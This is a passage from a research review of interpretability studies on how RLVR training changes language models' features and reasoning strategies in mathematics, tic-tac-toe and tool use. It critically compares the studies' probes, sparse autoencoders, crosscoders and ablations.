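A model can improve a lot without getting better at any single method. Suppose it has two methods, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 20% of the time. If it uses the better method on 30% of its attempts and the other on the rest, its success rate is 38%. If training raises the better method's share to 90% without improving either method, the success rate rises to 74%.

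In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) found this kind of shift in number puzzles, long arithmetic and hard MATH problems. They sorted solutions by approach, such as checking each inequality separately or checking them all at the end. They measured an approach's success rate by giving the model the beginning of a solution that used it. After RLVR, the models favoured the approaches with higher success rates, while the success rate of an approach sometimes hardly changed.

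This is only sometimes true, because other approaches did become more reliable. The categories also depend on a language model's judgement for two of the three tasks. A broad category could hide a new way of carrying out a familiar approach.

### Information that stays the same

Bangera and Gupta looked for changes inside a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model across 13 checkpoints. They took GSM8K problems the model had solved, put an arithmetic error in an early step of the solution, for example by adding 3 to a number or swapping an operator, and had the model write the rest. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to tell corrupted solutions from clean ones, using the activations at a later number that depended on the error.

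With the added 3, the probes' AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is chance. Another probe, trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, did little better than chance on the reasoning steps but reached 0.93 at the final answer token. Training had changed the activations at the final answer much more than those during the reasoning.

The first checkpoint comes from step 200, so the experiment can't detect anything that changed before then. From that step to the end, pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, which leaves little improvement to explain. The probes also had little room to improve in some places, such as layer 6, where their average AUROC was 0.983. A rerun with more data showed a variation of 0.034 at the main site, where the confidence interval was about ±0.020, so a small change remains possible.

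Probe results can also stay flat after a much larger improvement. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, a game simple enough for a program to find the best move in every position. The models chose the best move in 0.4% to 8.0% of positions before training, when forced to use the required answer format, and in 27% to 76% after training.

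Yet probes on a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model found almost the same information before and after training. Even before training, they perfectly decoded whose turn it was and how far the game had gone. They decoded the strategic situation and the board's symmetry class less well, and training changed those AUROCs by at most 0.005.

The model plainly learned to choose better moves, even though the probe results stayed flat. A probe tests whether information is present, and playing well also depends on using it. For instance, the probes could perfectly separate legal boards from impossible ones, but the model made ordinary moves on both. Nagar and Tan also read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, so the probes would miss anything it worked out while writing.

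They did find where the chosen move becomes fixed. They copied activations at the answer position from one board to another with a different best move. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the source board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 when nothing was copied and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. Layer 25 is close to the output, so the experiment shows that the model has chosen a move by then but reveals little about how it chose.

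### Features that grow stronger

Du and colleagues tracked features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of GRPO. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all later checkpoints, which avoids a weakness in the difficulty study. That study's claim of 13 newly built features relies on a dictionary fitted only to the model at the end of training.

About ten features near the output changed substantially. The ones that grew were active on arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between steps. Those that weakened were active on names and units from the problem and on connecting text. Adding the directions of the growing features to the base model had nearly the same effect as training:

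| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but in these results it recovers the full gain on the strict score. Most of that gain comes from formatting. The confidence intervals are consistent with a test set of 120 problems, on which GRPO would have added only about four correct answers when format is ignored.

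Longer training improved accuracy as well as format. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, 40.8% of answers were correct in any format, compared with 30.0% for the base model. About 86% of the growth in features had come in the first 50 steps of the original run, so accuracy improved more slowly than the format changed. That timing is another reason to be cautious about a study that starts at step 200.

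Prompting a base model with worked examples is another way to test what it can already do. In Du and colleagues' comparison, the examples raised the model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after RLVR. On MATH-500, which is harder, they raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RLVR. Prompting therefore achieved nearly all of RLVR's gain on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

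The SAE leaves just over half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so a new feature could be in the part it misses. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic test of whether RLVR can create new features but report no results from it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, using Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. Using crosscoders, they found that the base and trained models shared most features. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were almost exclusive to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few such features. A crosscoder covering all three models at once gave the same result.

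This agrees with the idea that RLVR mostly adjusts existing features, but crosscoders tend to miss small differences, and RLVR makes smaller changes than fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and report that the most distinctive features kept changing during reinforcement learning. However, they warn that feature numbers don't correspond across separately trained crosscoders. If few features differ much from the base model's, noise could also change which ones rank in the top 50 from one checkpoint to the next.

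Reinforcement learning can produce a distinctive feature when the task requires a new kind of output. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to call external tools. In a test of 40 prompts, amplifying one feature in the trained model raised the rate at which it named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points.

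A feature exclusive to the trained model doesn't prove that training added a new skill. In the work of Shportko and colleagues, the most distinctive features detected the template of a tool call, not the general idea of using a tool. Their crosscoder also reserved some features for the trained model in advance, so the exclusivity of those features partly reflects its design. When they passed the base model's activations through their crosscoders, the base model named a suitable tool on 6.8% of prompts, up from none, but never produced the template. Much of what the distinctive features added may therefore have been a way of writing the call.

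### Testing which features matter

Du and colleagues found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of format features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the arithmetic features had almost no effect on logic and science questions.

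Strengthening the same features in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RLVR. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. Training may have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already start. This doesn't fully support either side of the dispute, because the base model already had the features but couldn't use them in the same way.

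Shi and colleagues looked for features behind the improvement on tasks outside mathematics. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, then found features that were more active in the trained model on all five tasks, 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions, and amplifying them made the base models succeed on 12.5% to 56%.

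This selection of questions makes the results look stronger than they are. The trained model starts at 100% on these questions and the base model at zero, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. On a question with four options, a model that switches at random from its wrong answer to another option will be right a third of the time. Several of the reported gains are no larger than that. Repeating the test with the same number of random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features.

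*Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines a different kind of gain, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under rewards unrelated to correct reasoning. It locates the trigger for memorised answers in layers 18 to 20. Most of the effect lay in the MLPs, which process each token separately. Copying MLP activations from the trained model into the base model recovered much more accuracy than copying activations from the attention heads, which move information between tokens.

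The paper then reset the MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values before training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions but stayed at 70% on the newer LiveMathBench. These layers don't account for the whole effect, though. On Minerva, keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 gave 46% accuracy, below the base model's 50%.

The label "leaked" is also doubtful, because it was given to any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which could happen without a memorised answer. Resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on Minerva from 88% to 72%, but Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that this model had memorised Minerva. Some of the effect may come from other things those layers do, such as putting the answer in the right form.

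### Where the internal studies agree

| Study | Model and task | What it measured | Test of cause | Difficulty varied in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo 2, 1 billion; GSM8K | Whether activations reveal planted errors | None | No |
| Du and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion; mathematics | Feature strength in one shared dictionary | Adding and removing features | Partly |
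| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion, and Qwen2.5, 7 billion; training on mathematics | Shared and model-specific features | Amplifying and removing features, on selected questions | No |
| Nagar and Tan | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, 0.5 to 1.5 billion; tic-tac-toe | Whether activations reveal properties of the board | Copying activations between boards | No |
| *Spurious Rewards Paradox* | Mainly Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion; mathematics | Layers behind gains from faulty rewards | Copying activations, resetting weights and scaling neurons | No |
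| Shportko and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion; tool calls | Features specific to the trained model | Amplifying features | No |

In the mathematics and game studies, RLVR mostly changes how strongly a model uses information and features it already has. *Sparse but Critical*, a 2026 paper that Bangera and Gupta cite, found that next-token probabilities hardly change at most positions but change a lot at a few.

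The studies disagree about where the important changes occur. Du and colleagues found the largest ones near the output, while *Spurious Rewards Paradox* points to layers 18 to 20 of a network of similar depth. Nagar and Tan report that the main pattern in the middle layers changed during training, from whose turn it is to the stage of the game. This evidence is weaker than that from their probes, because it comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which keeps similar points together but doesn't reliably preserve the large-scale layout.

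Only Du and colleagues' study compares difficulty levels. The same features grew whether the model trained on hard MATH problems alone or on a mix of GSM8K and MATH, but they grew only about half as much on the hard problems. The weaker growth is consistent with the hard set producing fewer mixed groups. However, the two sets also differ in subject matter, and neither was sorted by the model's own success rate.

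### New solutions from old steps

Amplifying steps a model can already do can let it solve problems that were out of its reach. Suppose a problem takes 64 steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The model then solves the problem about once in 1.6 million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 97%, the model solves the problem on 14% of its attempts. This would look like a new ability when measured by pass@256, even though measurements of the network's features would show old ones becoming more reliable.

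Huang and colleagues' one-layer transformer learned to solve long series in roughly this way. A single training run can therefore both reweight a model's existing features and enable it to solve new problems.

Ordinary GRPO can start this process only if the model sometimes solves the problem, because otherwise there is no successful solution to amplify. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this to explain Yue and colleagues' result. It argues that problems at the edge of a model's ability most need new reasoning but produce no successful solutions to reinforce. The paper proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit.

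Problems that the model rarely solves also provide little training signal, because few of their groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Updates from other problems can meanwhile lower their success rates, which would produce the loss in pass@k at large k. Larger groups should help. When Yue and colleagues increased the rollouts per problem from eight to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

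A model that never solves a problem can still improve on it by training on other problems that share its steps, or with outside help such as a partial solution. Whether RLVR adds new reasoning or amplifies what was there may therefore depend on which other problems are in the training set. To test this, researchers could take problems that a base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts and train on them with and without related problems of intermediate difficulty. They would need to measure pass@k at large k and track the same internal features in both runs.
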